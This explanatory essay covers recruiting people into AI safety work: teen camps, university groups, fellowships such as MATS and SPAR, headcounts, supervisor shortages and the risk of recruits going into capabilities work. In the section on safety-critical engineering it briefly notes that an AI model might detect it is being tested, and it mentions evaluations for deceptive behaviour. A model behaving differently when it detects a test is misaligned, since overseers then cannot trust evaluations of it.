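# Recruiting younger generations into AI safety and communicating across generations

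## Who works on AI safety and how they came to it

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious or catastrophic harm. People in the field worry that criminals or states could use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that humans could lose control of systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Before 2017, only a few organisations and individuals did serious work on these problems. The field now has institutes, funders, training programmes and job boards, and most of its researchers appear to be young. Its members disagree about where to find new people and how to pass the work on to them.

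People define AI safety differently. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, technical or not. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a narrower definition to sort conference papers: research that aligns, interprets or secures highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on biased hiring algorithms falls outside both definitions and belongs to a neighbouring field, AI ethics. Silva thinks separating the two fields is a mistake because it lets researchers treat racism as less important than catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the sample, eight mentioned race.

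### The work and its older relatives

Much of the field's work is technical research. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained network to learn how it produces its answers. Others write evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour) or work on security to stop outsiders from stealing models.

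Policy work is more varied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, includes legal research, lobbying and writing internal rules at AI companies in this category. Generalists work in operations, management, communication or recruitment. Their tasks include handling contracts and making sure researchers are paid. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to an estimate in the same review.

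Safety-critical engineering is much older than AI safety. It deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do grave damage, such as reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. Its practitioners list the ways a system can fail, estimate how likely each failure is, add backups, and argue to a regulator that the design is safe before the aircraft can fly or the reactor can start. AI developers have adopted some of this approach. The largest publish frameworks with thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards if a model proves able to give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Silva notes that the companies designed these frameworks internally, without public consultation, whereas a reactor needs a regulator's licence.

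AI engineering also differs from aircraft and reactor engineering. An aircraft designer specifies each part and knows what it is for. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then have to find out what it can do, so nobody can list its failures in advance with the same confidence. They also have no long record of accidents to learn from. People who test AI models have to allow for the possibility that a model can detect that it is being tested, a problem reactor inspectors don't have.

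For someone looking for a job, though, the most important difference is that AI safety had none of the degree courses, professional bodies or career ladders that nuclear and aerospace engineering have. The field had to create its own entry routes.

### Field-building and the pipeline

Field-building is work that enlarges or improves a field by recruiting, training, funding or placing people, rather than by doing research or policy work directly. For example, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has offered free online courses, a $2,000 scholarship for students who find a research mentor, $250,000 in prizes for new safety tests, and free access to a cluster of powerful computers. The talent pipeline is the steps from first hearing of a field to holding a job in it, and field-builders try to make each step easier to find and take.

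People often first learn about AI safety from popular videos, podcasts and essays, according to 80,000 Hours. Hanna, a hypothetical second-year computer science student, first hears of it in a video about where AI might be heading. She looks for other people who take the question seriously and finds a university group, a student-run club that teaches AI safety and helps its members into programmes and jobs. For a term, she meets the same eight people every week in the club's reading group to argue over a set text. If her university had no group, she could take much the same course online with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a staff of seven.

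By spring Hanna has friends in the field and some idea of what she would like to work on, but no evidence that she can do it. To get some, she applies to four fellowships, which are fixed-term and usually mentored programmes in which newcomers do research or other work in the field. Three reject her, and MATS, one of the best known, accepts her. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so one acceptance in four is better than average. The summer 2026 MATS programme gave each fellow twelve weeks with an established researcher as mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 worth of computing, housing, meals and a research manager to keep the project moving. About three-quarters of fellows then stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS Research, the nonprofit behind the programme, has made the terms more generous for the cohort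 that starts in January 2027, offering $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

Hanna's paper may matter less for getting a job than her mentor's opinion of her. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, counted for more than credentials or publications. Her mentor writes to a nonprofit that tests new models, and it hires her. Her time-to-impact, the time between entering a programme and doing useful full-time work, is about two years.

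Some real careers look a lot like this. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has collected several, including Adam Kaufman's, which she describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, met a senior researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research at a student retreat, went to Redwood through MATS, took time off from his degree and stayed at Redwood. He partly credits a conversation in a hot tub for the job. Other careers take far longer. Marius Hobbhahn took about eight years to get from first contact to full-time work. Someone gave him a book on superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and machine learning, began safety research on the side in 2022, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

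Bergal also reports a 2023 survey of 329 people, most of whom worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without a list to choose from, a quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. These shares are probably too high, because Coefficient Giving funds many of these programmes, ran the survey and found some respondents through them. The answers also mainly reflect the years 2020 to 2022.

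Hanna's route suits researchers much better than people in other roles. Field-builders quoted by 80,000 Hours expect around 2,000 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in all other fellowships. A talented events manager or accountant who wants to work in AI safety has no comparable sequence of steps to follow, and often gets in by knowing someone.

### How large the field is

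The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, citing estimates by Benjamin Todd and Stephen McAleese. That is roughly 50% growth a year. 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to field-building and partly to the surge of interest in AI that followed large language models, but nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

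The total includes both technical and non-technical staff. Headcounts like this rely on lists of known organisations and guesses about how many of their employees work on safety. They omit people such as a professor who spends half her time on the subject but never uses the label, and they include some people at broad institutes whose work has little to do with catastrophe. They probably miss more people than they wrongly include.

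Published research gives a second measure, with a different rule for what counts. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and found that safety was the main subject of 0.5% of the papers from 2020 and 6.4% of those from 2025. Because the conferences also nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,300. Papers in this area usually have several authors, so many people must now be contributing to safety research without being among the thousand or so who do it full time at a recognised organisation.

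The headcount for 2026 is less certain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the field lacks a reasonably reliable count and ought to have one. Indirect signs suggest that the 2025 figure is already out of date. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If that number and the 2025 headcount used the same definition, one very small course provider would have taught almost the entire field. It seems likelier that the field has grown well past the old total, that BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more broadly, or both. The review forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the whole field's 2025 headcount, though not all of them will find work in the field.

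### How old its people are

Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them also hold to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people far in the future should weigh heavily in decisions now. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who followed the community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions and described a close-knit network that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. Bergal thinks that newcomers since about 2023 more often discover AI safety directly, so the ages of people in effective altruism are a weaker guide to the ages of people in AI safety than they used to be. The movement's ages are still better documented than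 the field's.

The effective altruism community tends to look younger than it is. In *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, Bar (2025) looked around one of its conferences in the San Francisco Bay Area that February and estimated an average age in the mid-twenties or so. A reader replied that the conference's feedback survey gave a mean of 30 and a median of 29. David Moss, one of the researchers who run the movement's regular member survey, wrote in the discussion under the essay that the median respondent was 27 in 2020 and 31 at the end of 2024. Half of the respondents had first become involved by the age of 24. Members are young compared with the staff of most professions, but the typical member is some years past university, and the community is getting older.

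The evidence for AI safety is thinner. In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most of the researchers were under 30 and most of the effective altruists were over 30. Among the researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and only about 40% of all the researchers had been involved for two years or more. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two online forums, which may well have attracted people with time to spare and missed busy senior people. Yet 18% of the researchers said that they led or helped to lead an organisation, so either some senior people did respond or people can become leaders in this field quite early.

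A sample recruited mostly through an academic conference looks more established. The 93 AI safety and ethics researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) averaged 4.4 years of experience in the area, and 68% held a doctorate or were finishing one. By contrast, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), which surveyed people doing or considering longtermist work, found that 39% had or were pursuing a doctorate and 61% had studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities. Neither sample represents the whole field, and years of experience don't reliably indicate age, because a fifty-year-old may have changed careers recently. The safest reading is that AI safety researchers are mostly in their twenties and thirties, and that few have worked in the field for long.

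Some field-builders would renew this workforce by prioritising students and teenagers, since people who start at twenty can work for decades. Others would recruit experienced people, and can cite the hiring managers who told MATS Research that they lack senior researchers to supervise the juniors already arriving. A broader aim is to persuade young people as members of the public, who would vote, campaign and argue for safer AI without working on it. There is also a case for worrying less about who joins and more about building institutions that can hand work on from one group of people to the next, as the longest space missions have had to do. The choice depends on how much time remains before transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, and on whether early contact with the field leads to lasting careers. It also depends on lessons from other technologies about replacing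 an ageing or missing workforce, and on which messages and messengers people of different ages will listen to.

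## The case for recruiting students and teenagers

People settle much of their working lives in a few years around the end of school. They pick subjects, then a degree, then a first internship, and each choice makes some later ones harder. Non-Trivial, which runs online research programmes for people aged 14 to 20, wants to reach young people before they make these "option-constraining decisions". A pupil who hears about AI safety at sixteen can choose mathematics or law with it in mind, while someone who hears about it at forty usually has to give something up to act on it.

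Advocates of early recruitment also think schools do too little for talented pupils. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, by the director of Leaf, another programme for teenagers, argues that clever pupils get plenty of encouragement to prove their intelligence and win a university place, but hardly any help in deciding how to use that intelligence. Staff at the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme that has since closed, complained that much of the world's talent was stuck in high school, rowing to get into Harvard.

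Students can also move quickly, since few have a mortgage or a senior job to leave. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start university groups, says strong students quite often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports these groups and funds the Seeding Initiative, has cut its estimate for its most promising participants from years to months. Both estimates are for the strongest participants, and the typical student takes longer.

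Students who are recruited may also recruit others. Yixiong Hao, a third-year computer science student who co-directs the AI safety group at Georgia Tech, told the university's news service that a student can do little directly in the next three to five years and has "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems". In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv recommend looking for first-years, partly because those who are convinced can help run the group for several years. More than 90% of the group's organisers and active members had taken its introductory course, but fewer than 20% of those who took the course became active members, so the group has to teach many students to replace its leaders. This recruiting reduces risk only once some of the people involved move from recruiting to safety work.

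### Programmes for school pupils

The oldest programme still running is the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free residential camp for about thirty mathematically gifted pupils. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) recounts how Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang, a mix of AI researchers and safety advocates, started it in 2012. Most of the pupils had already won medals at mathematics or computing olympiads, so the founders thought they rarely needed more mathematics. The founders taught estimation, cognitive biases and how to argue productively, with some improvisation games. In 2016 and 2017 they also held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and related subjects. They came to think that conversations after class often had more effect than the classes, so they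 set aside time for them each day.

The camp has kept that format. SPARC's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026*, a funding appeal, lists AI safety classes by staff who have worked at MATS and BlueDot, a class on markets by a former trader, and a contest in rough estimation. Students also run their own projects, and one group built a zip line to carry food between two buildings. Trading firms gave $120,000, and SPARC would like other donors so that it does not depend on them alone.

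SPARC inspired the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a camp for ages 16 to 19. FABRIC, the team that runs ESPR, also runs the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) for ages 16 to 21. PAIR teaches both how current AI systems work and mathematical theories of the human mind. According to FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, each camp lasted eleven days in Somerset in the summer of 2026, and teaching, food and lodging were free.

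The Atlas Fellowship tried the same idea with far more money. When it launched in 2022, it offered about 100 people aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the FTX Future Fund gave $5 million each, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page. Applicants for the second year first filled in a form that took under an hour. Those who got through spent two to five hours writing short answers to questions such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music, and then had video interviews.

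The scholarships drew criticism. *Atlas Fellowship*, an essay on the same forum by a rejected applicant, put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. The essay pointed out that SPARC and ESPR already attracted gifted teenagers without paying them, and that many fellows reportedly had parents who could afford university. One reader answered that $50,000 would have spared him months of tutoring and dull software work early in his research career. Another replied that this was a good reason to give young adults money, but not to restrict it to academic expenses, as Atlas did. The critics made the stronger case, and in its second year Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000.

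Fellows rated the Atlas Fellowship 9 out of 10 straight afterwards and again months later, and the organisers judged it "fairly transformative" for about 30% of them. The organisers nonetheless closed it in November 2023. A co-founder explained in the fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) that funders were unlikely to support growth to hundreds of students a year, that the programme had worked less well than hoped, and that staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The last reason counts against recruiting teenagers, because it came from people who had argued for doing so and had done it for two years.

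Leaf ran three residential programmes in Britain between 2021 and 2023, then switched to online courses after a follow-up study of the third programme found disappointing results for the money. The courses now take about five hours a week for five weeks. Pupils do the reading at home and join a weekly discussion call in groups of about five, often led by a former student. The advertised subject matters a good deal for recruitment. When Leaf offered three courses at the same time in early 2024, one called The Mathematics of Morality attracted five times as many applications as the one about AI.

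Non-Trivial asks for more independent work. Participants choose a problem, research it with a mentor and can win scholarships or grants to continue. It runs a short research course in late winter and a selective fellowship in the summer. Non-Trivial now shares a legal parent with Leaf, and the two describe their 2026 results in *Help us find and support the world's most talented*. Both programmes select teenagers who were likely to do well at something anyway. Non-Trivial's winter course admitted 13.9% of 3,823 applicants, and Leaf admitted 11.2% in winter and 13.5% in summer. The median student admitted to Non-Trivial's winter course scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults on a puzzle test.

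| Programme | Format | Students | Approximate cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, 2026 | Camp, 11 days | About 30 | $3,300 to $5,000 |
| Atlas, 2022 | Camp, 11 days | 106 to 111 | $27,000, plus a scholarship of up to $50,000 |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | Online course and summer fellowship | 542 completions | $550 |
| Leaf, 2026 | Online, five weeks | 684 completions | $110 |

The Atlas figure is $2.9 million of programme spending divided by 106 participants, both as listed in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which draws on the organisation's 2022 tax return. That sum is too small to have included the scholarships in full. The Leaf figure leaves out year-round costs such as writing courses and insurance, and parents' voluntary, sliding-scale fees more than covered the costs it does include. Even with generous corrections, a place at a camp costs several times as much as a place online.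 A camp also gives participants eleven days together, which alumni tend to value most and which a weekly call cannot reproduce.

The online programmes lost their main funder despite their low cost. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, withdrew from high school programmes, leaving Non-Trivial with an unexpected gap of about $360,000 for 2025, even though its grantmaker at Open Philanthropy had said it met the funder's bar for cost-effectiveness. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2025) records a final "exit grant" of $916,374 over two years. Another foundation, Carina Initiatives, has since become the anchor funder of both programmes, which plan to take 1,600 students in the coming year.

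### University groups and mentored research

Coefficient Giving has put much more money into students who are closer to a first job. In 2026 it gave Kairos a two-year grant of $50 million, one of its largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to twelve when it announced the grant, and aimed for eighteen by the end of the year. The grant will fund university groups, mentored research, workshops, a residency for generalists and an incubator for new organisations.

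Kairos supports university groups through a programme called Pathfinder. Students who run a group or want to start one can apply for a budget and mentoring from an experienced organiser. Groups without legal status get a payment card with a spending cap, issued through a sponsoring nonprofit, so that students don't have to take grant money into their personal bank accounts. Kairos took over funding these groups from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In autumn 2025, partway through that growth, Kairos counted 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

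Pathfinder helps people who have already come forward, but at most universities nobody has. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Its founders, who have run groups themselves, think able students hold back because starting a group means speaking in public and becoming "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and because it takes a lot of time from people who have other ambitions. So the initiative looks for students who might start a group, tries to persuade them, and is considering sending experienced organisers to do some of the early work.

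Kairos's other large programme, SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), gives people a first research project in AI safety by pairing them with a mentor for three months of part-time, remote work. Mentors give two to ten hours a week and typically have the research experience of a late doctoral student or a former MATS fellow. Mentees can be undergraduates, doctoral students or professionals, and SPAR says that many have never done research before. People apply to particular projects, and each mentor judges applications separately, so the odds vary widely between projects. In autumn 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR reports that people who applied to one or two projects that season had a 13% chance of a place, compared with 20% for those who applied to three to five.

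Competition has become much stiffer since then. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people, or more than 8%. Kairos says that many of the extra applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also risen, though more slowly. Applicants often attribute their interest to recent events, such as Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Growth on this scale requires hundreds of mentors, who are much harder to find than students.

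Kairos has traced about 80 people who took part in its programmes and now work full time at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for what every past participant was doing, then staff checked each match and removed anyone whose employer fell short of a fairly demanding standard. Kairos calls the result conservative, and the method would miss people with little public information online, but Kairos also decided which employers counted. By late 2025 it had supported more than 800 people through SPAR and more than 120 organisers, so roughly one participant in eleven or twelve may have reached such a job, although some of the 80 probably joined after that and other participants have had little time to find work. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80. It cites surveys from before and after its programmes, and the many people who had dealt with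 no other organisation. Dividing $50 million by 80 would not give a meaningful cost per person, since the money pays for the next two years and the 80 came through when Kairos was tiny.

### One group's year at Georgia Tech

Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech in 2022. It now has a ten-member board and 50 to 100 active members. Its main offering is an introductory fellowship, a six-week reading and discussion course with a technical and a policy version. The course is a much smaller commitment than a research fellowship such as MATS. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* gives enough detail to follow a year's intake from application to outcome.

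The group received 244 applications in the autumn and accepted about 80. In the spring it received 115 and accepted 89. The organisers regret being so strict in the autumn, when they lacked room for several people who would have been excellent. Only about two-fifths of those accepted over the year were undergraduates. The rest were master's students, doctoral students and people outside the university. In the autumn the technical course accepted 27% of its undergraduate applicants and 53% of its master's applicants. This fitted a plan that Yixiong and Parv had set out in 2025. They expected that a good first-year would need at least two years to become technically useful, while many graduate students would only have to apply their existing research to a new problem.

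Technical cohorts then shrank to about half their starting size and policy cohorts to 85%, which suggests that around 100 people finished. Many participants stopped doing the reading. Several attempts at follow-up activities also failed. About 40 people joined self-study groups based on a demanding technical course, and two of them still work with the initiative. The organisers set up six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable. They also offered to help graduates of the course approach outside mentors after a short research sprint, but nobody pursued a project.

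More than 15 members nonetheless won paid fellowships or full-time roles, at places including MATS and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The organisers now think that a few very motivated people account for most of their results, and that long one-to-one conversations are more effective than talks. They give the example of Parv, who went to dinner with Yixiong, became an organiser within about a week, later won a fellowship and is now METR's chief of staff. Almost everyone who did well had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the group may have been better at finding such people than at getting others interested. Either would be useful to the field, but if the group mostly found people who were already interested, a bigger course would mostly add people who drop out.

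The organisers call this an outlier year, and other groups have found conversion harder. At the University of British Columbia, UBC AI Safety had more than 50 participants and 12 leaders but saw only small shifts towards safety careers. Its founders blamed the competition for places, a lack of local role models and the ordinary constraints of student life. Every group also loses its leaders when they graduate. Yixiong and Parv advise organisers to write how-to guides and keep shared lists of contacts, since a group may do more after its founders leave than before.

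### What programmes owe to minors

A camp takes sixteen-year-olds away from home and puts them with adults they admire, who may believe that AI could kill everyone. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021), which supports the movement's groups and events, acknowledged that work with high school students carries risks that are rarer or absent with university students. It asked organisers to tell its community health team about any such programme so the team could advise them. It thought these risks were worth tracking and reducing but would not normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project.

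That guidance suited a handful of small programmes. Leaf's first residential course had 16 pupils in 2021, and its two 2026 cohorts produced 684 graduates, so a rare problem that might not have appeared in the first group would probably appear in the second. Leaf has reported anecdotal signs of some of the feared harms, including teenagers who felt overwhelmed. Non-Trivial says that participants in its winter 2026 course reported no harm from content, ideology or personal relations, either on its feedback form or on an anonymous one. This is somewhat reassuring, but 115 of the 532 people admitted did not finish, and unhappy teenagers may have left without reporting a problem.

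Teenagers also need room to change their minds, and most programmes say they provide it. Zhang told Davey that SPARC discusses effective altruism a lot but that "we don't push the students to become EA". Atlas said it selected for reasoning and initiative rather than agreement with its values, and wanted instructors who would help participants clarify their own values. But in *SPARC applications are now live*, a former student recalls that SPARC's founders originally wanted to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism. Leaf treats changes in pupils' career plans and their views of the world's biggest problems as signs of success.

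There is nothing sinister about this, since teachers of any subject hope that some pupils will take it up. But an organisation that raises money by showing how many minds it has changed has a reason to pressure students, whatever its instructors intend, and a sixteen-year-old would find that pressure hard to notice. Organisers can guard against this by telling pupils and parents what the funders hope for, teaching the strongest arguments against worrying about AI risk alongside the arguments for it, and letting participants pick their own topics, as Non-Trivial does. They can also avoid large scholarships, which give teenagers a financial reason not to disagree with the funders.

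### Leaving university for a crowded field

University students are adults, but they can still make a serious mistake. Kairos attributes some of its faster results to people making "highly risky lateral moves", including dropping out of university to work on AI safety. An organiser from the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, knew of three students there who had left, and thought that the students most serious about making a difference within a few years tend to leave.

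Students face poor odds of winning a place. If each application had an independent 3% chance of success, which is better than many fellowships offer, a student who made five would have about a 14% chance of at least one place, and one who made ten would have about 26%. Real chances are more uneven because selectors look for similar things, so strong candidates collect several offers while most people get none. The Georgia Tech organisers say that graduates of their introductory course generally don't yet meet the standard for a programme like MATS. Even a student who wins a place may be looking for work again within a year.

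Supporters reply that hardly any of these programmes require students to leave their studies. University groups meet weekly during term, SPAR is part-time and remote, and MATS has a summer programme. Adam Kaufman took time off from Harvard rather than dropping out. Those who believe that transformative AI is only a few years away add that finishing a degree has a downside too, because it may take up the years in which students could be most useful.

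That argument can justify leaving for a job offer. It is a much weaker reason to leave before applying, because students can apply while enrolled, and a leave of absence lets them return to the degree if the work ends. Programmes should be careful about encouraging students to leave, because they benefit if the risk works out, while the student bears the loss if it doesn't. They could publish admission rates and what happened to the applicants they rejected, so that students can see the odds before giving anything up.

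### Recruits who end up building AI

Most of the skills that make a good safety researcher also make a good capabilities researcher, someone who works to make AI systems more powerful. There are more capabilities jobs, and they often pay very well. A reader of Kairos's announcement asked how the organisation would keep its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. A university group organiser replied that safety is so much more neglected that training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worth it, and that Kairos's real ratio was much better. The reader was not persuaded, and asked what would happen if AI progress already involved nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

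Suppose that 100 people work on safety and 900 on capabilities, and that a training programme adds 50 people to each group. Safety's share of the total rises from 10% to 13.6% (150 of 1,100 people), but the number of people working on capabilities also grows by 5.6%. The organiser can cite safety's larger share as a success, while a reader can object that the programme also expanded capabilities research.

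To compare them, suppose also that dangerous AI arrives after 9,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. Without the programme, 900 capabilities researchers take ten years to do that work, and 100 safety researchers do 1,000 researcher-years in the same period. With the programme, dangerous AI arrives about six months sooner, but 150 safety researchers do about 1,420 researcher-years before then, which is 42% more. The gain disappears only if the programme produces nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, which is the ratio the field started with.

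The organiser is right if safety depends mainly on how much research people finish before the deadline. The reader's worry is more justified if safety depends mainly on how much time is left, because a legislature may need several years to pass a law, and extra researchers would not make up for six lost months. Safety research can also speed up AI, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell.

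Actual programmes seem to do better than sending one person into capabilities for each one who goes into safety. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If all the others had gone into capabilities, which is surely too pessimistic, 100 trainees would split 80 to 20. Safety's share in the example would then reach 16.4%, and capabilities research would grow by only 2.2%. Some trainees would have joined an AI company anyway, so the programme doesn't add them to capabilities work. However, MATS takes people who have already shown commitment, while a teenager at a summer camp has ten years to become interested in something else.

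The example also assumes that every researcher has equal impact, which makes the programmes look better. They select for exceptional ability, and one alumnus who finds a much better way to train models could outweigh dozens who do modest safety work. The organiser who defended Kairos said it tries to admit people who care about the outcome and encourages them to think about whether a safety job at an AI company is a good idea. The reader wanted to go further, with a robust programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they think they are making things worse.

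## The case for recruiting experienced people first

Every student who enters AI safety needs a supervisor. Those who favour recruiting experienced people first think the field already attracts plenty of capable graduates but lacks people who can train them, run the organisations that employ them and represent the field to a minister or a company board. Someone who moves into AI safety mid-career might do some of these jobs within months, while a second-year student would need years to learn them.

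### What employers lack

John Teichman of MATS interviewed employers and funders in late 2025, and they said that many talented juniors were entering the field but few senior researchers had time for them. Each senior can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, so employers pick people who need hardly any guidance, most of whom are already experienced. A few larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

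*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on about three years of published posts, collected in late April 2026, and on five interviews with senior operations staff. It lists research managers among the hardest people to find, although a good one needn't be an outstanding researcher. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are also scarce, and an organisation without one may be unable to take on more researchers. For these roles, employers want experienced people who share the mission, but they mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

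Policy work has a similar gap. People MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how a regulation gets made. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and which documents don't capture. Age also matters in policy work, because powerful people tend to be older. Bar points out that the median age in the US House of Representatives is about 58.

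These two reviews are weaker evidence than they seem. *Talent Constraints* takes much of its account of research jobs from MATS, as its author acknowledges, so the second review partly repeats the first. Teichman chose organisations that MATS already knew and summarised his impressions without counting answers. Employers in any industry also prefer to hire people someone else has trained.

Job adverts are a separate source of evidence, and they fit what the hiring managers told MATS. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) used employers' own hiring systems to count 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the advert asked for two years' experience at most. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title. The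 remaining half did not clearly indicate a level, and some of those jobs may well suit a graduate, so 6% is a minimum. The count also leaves out jobs that employers fill through people they know.

The shortage is worse outside research. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* reports that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract only a few.

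### When more entrants stop producing more researchers

A simple model shows why the shortage of supervisors matters. Suppose the field has 200 researchers who are able and willing to supervise, each can guide three juniors at a time, and a junior needs three years before working independently and supervising others. That makes 600 places, of which 200 open each year. Suppose also that 80% of supervised juniors stay in the field, the share MATS reports for its earlier alumni.

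Call the number of people who want to start each year *E*, the number of supervisors *S*, the juniors per supervisor *k*, the years of training *T* and the share who stay *r*. The number of new independent researchers each year, once the first juniors have finished training, is

*r* × (the smaller of *E* and *kS/T*).

With these numbers *kS/T* is 200. Below 200 entrants a year, ten more entrants yield eight more researchers. Above 200, they yield none.

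| Entrants a year | Supervisors | Juniors per supervisor | Juniors who get a place each year | Share who stay | New researchers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 3 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 3 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 267 | 80% | 213 |

In the fourth row, supervisors respond to the crowd by taking six juniors each, and the share who stay halves because supervisors have too little time for each one. The field still gets 160 researchers a year, but 240 people leave disappointed, up from 40. In the last row, research managers take over enough work that each supervisor can guide four juniors as well as before. That adds as many researchers as finding 67 more supervisors would, and some research managers could come from laboratories or software companies outside the field.

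The limit rises over time because juniors become supervisors. In three years the 200 supervisors train 600 juniors, 480 of whom stay, so the field then has 680 people who can supervise, provided none of the original 200 leaves. That is about 50% growth a year, roughly the rate 80,000 Hours estimated for the whole field between 2017 and 2025. A field growing this fast can still have far more applicants than it can train.

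Suppose a programme persuades 50 experienced researchers to switch into AI safety. They need a year to learn the subject, and half of them give up or turn out to be unsuitable. The other 25 take on 75 juniors, and three years later 60 of those juniors are working independently. By the end of the fourth year the programme has added 85 researchers. Fifty extra graduates would have added none, because existing supervisors had no places for them. If supervisors had had places to spare, 40 of the 50 graduates would have become independent researchers, while the mid-career programme would have added only 25, since nobody would have needed its recruits as mentors. Whether to recruit experienced people first therefore depends largely on whether a shortage of supervisors is what limits the field's growth.

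Research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, which suggests a shortage of supervisors. If each supervisor trains three juniors at a time and training takes three years, 2,000 new starters a year would need 2,000 supervisors, about twice the number of people who worked in the field in any role in 2025. That overstates the problem, because some people do more than one fellowship and others already have jobs to return to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so admission standards must be holding numbers down, rather than a shortage of places. Supervisors could still be scarce, because a fellowship mentor gives a junior a few hours a week for three months, whereas an employer takes on years of supervision. The shortage probably limits first jobs more than fellowships, so adding fellowships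 mostly increases the number of people waiting for jobs.

Even then, extra applicants have some value, because employers can choose better people from a larger pool and a few of those they reject will teach themselves.

### Is AI replacing junior researchers?

The model assumes that organisations will keep needing juniors, but many of the people MATS interviewed doubt this. Employers currently want people who can quickly run experiments for somebody else's research plan, though they expect demand for this kind of junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

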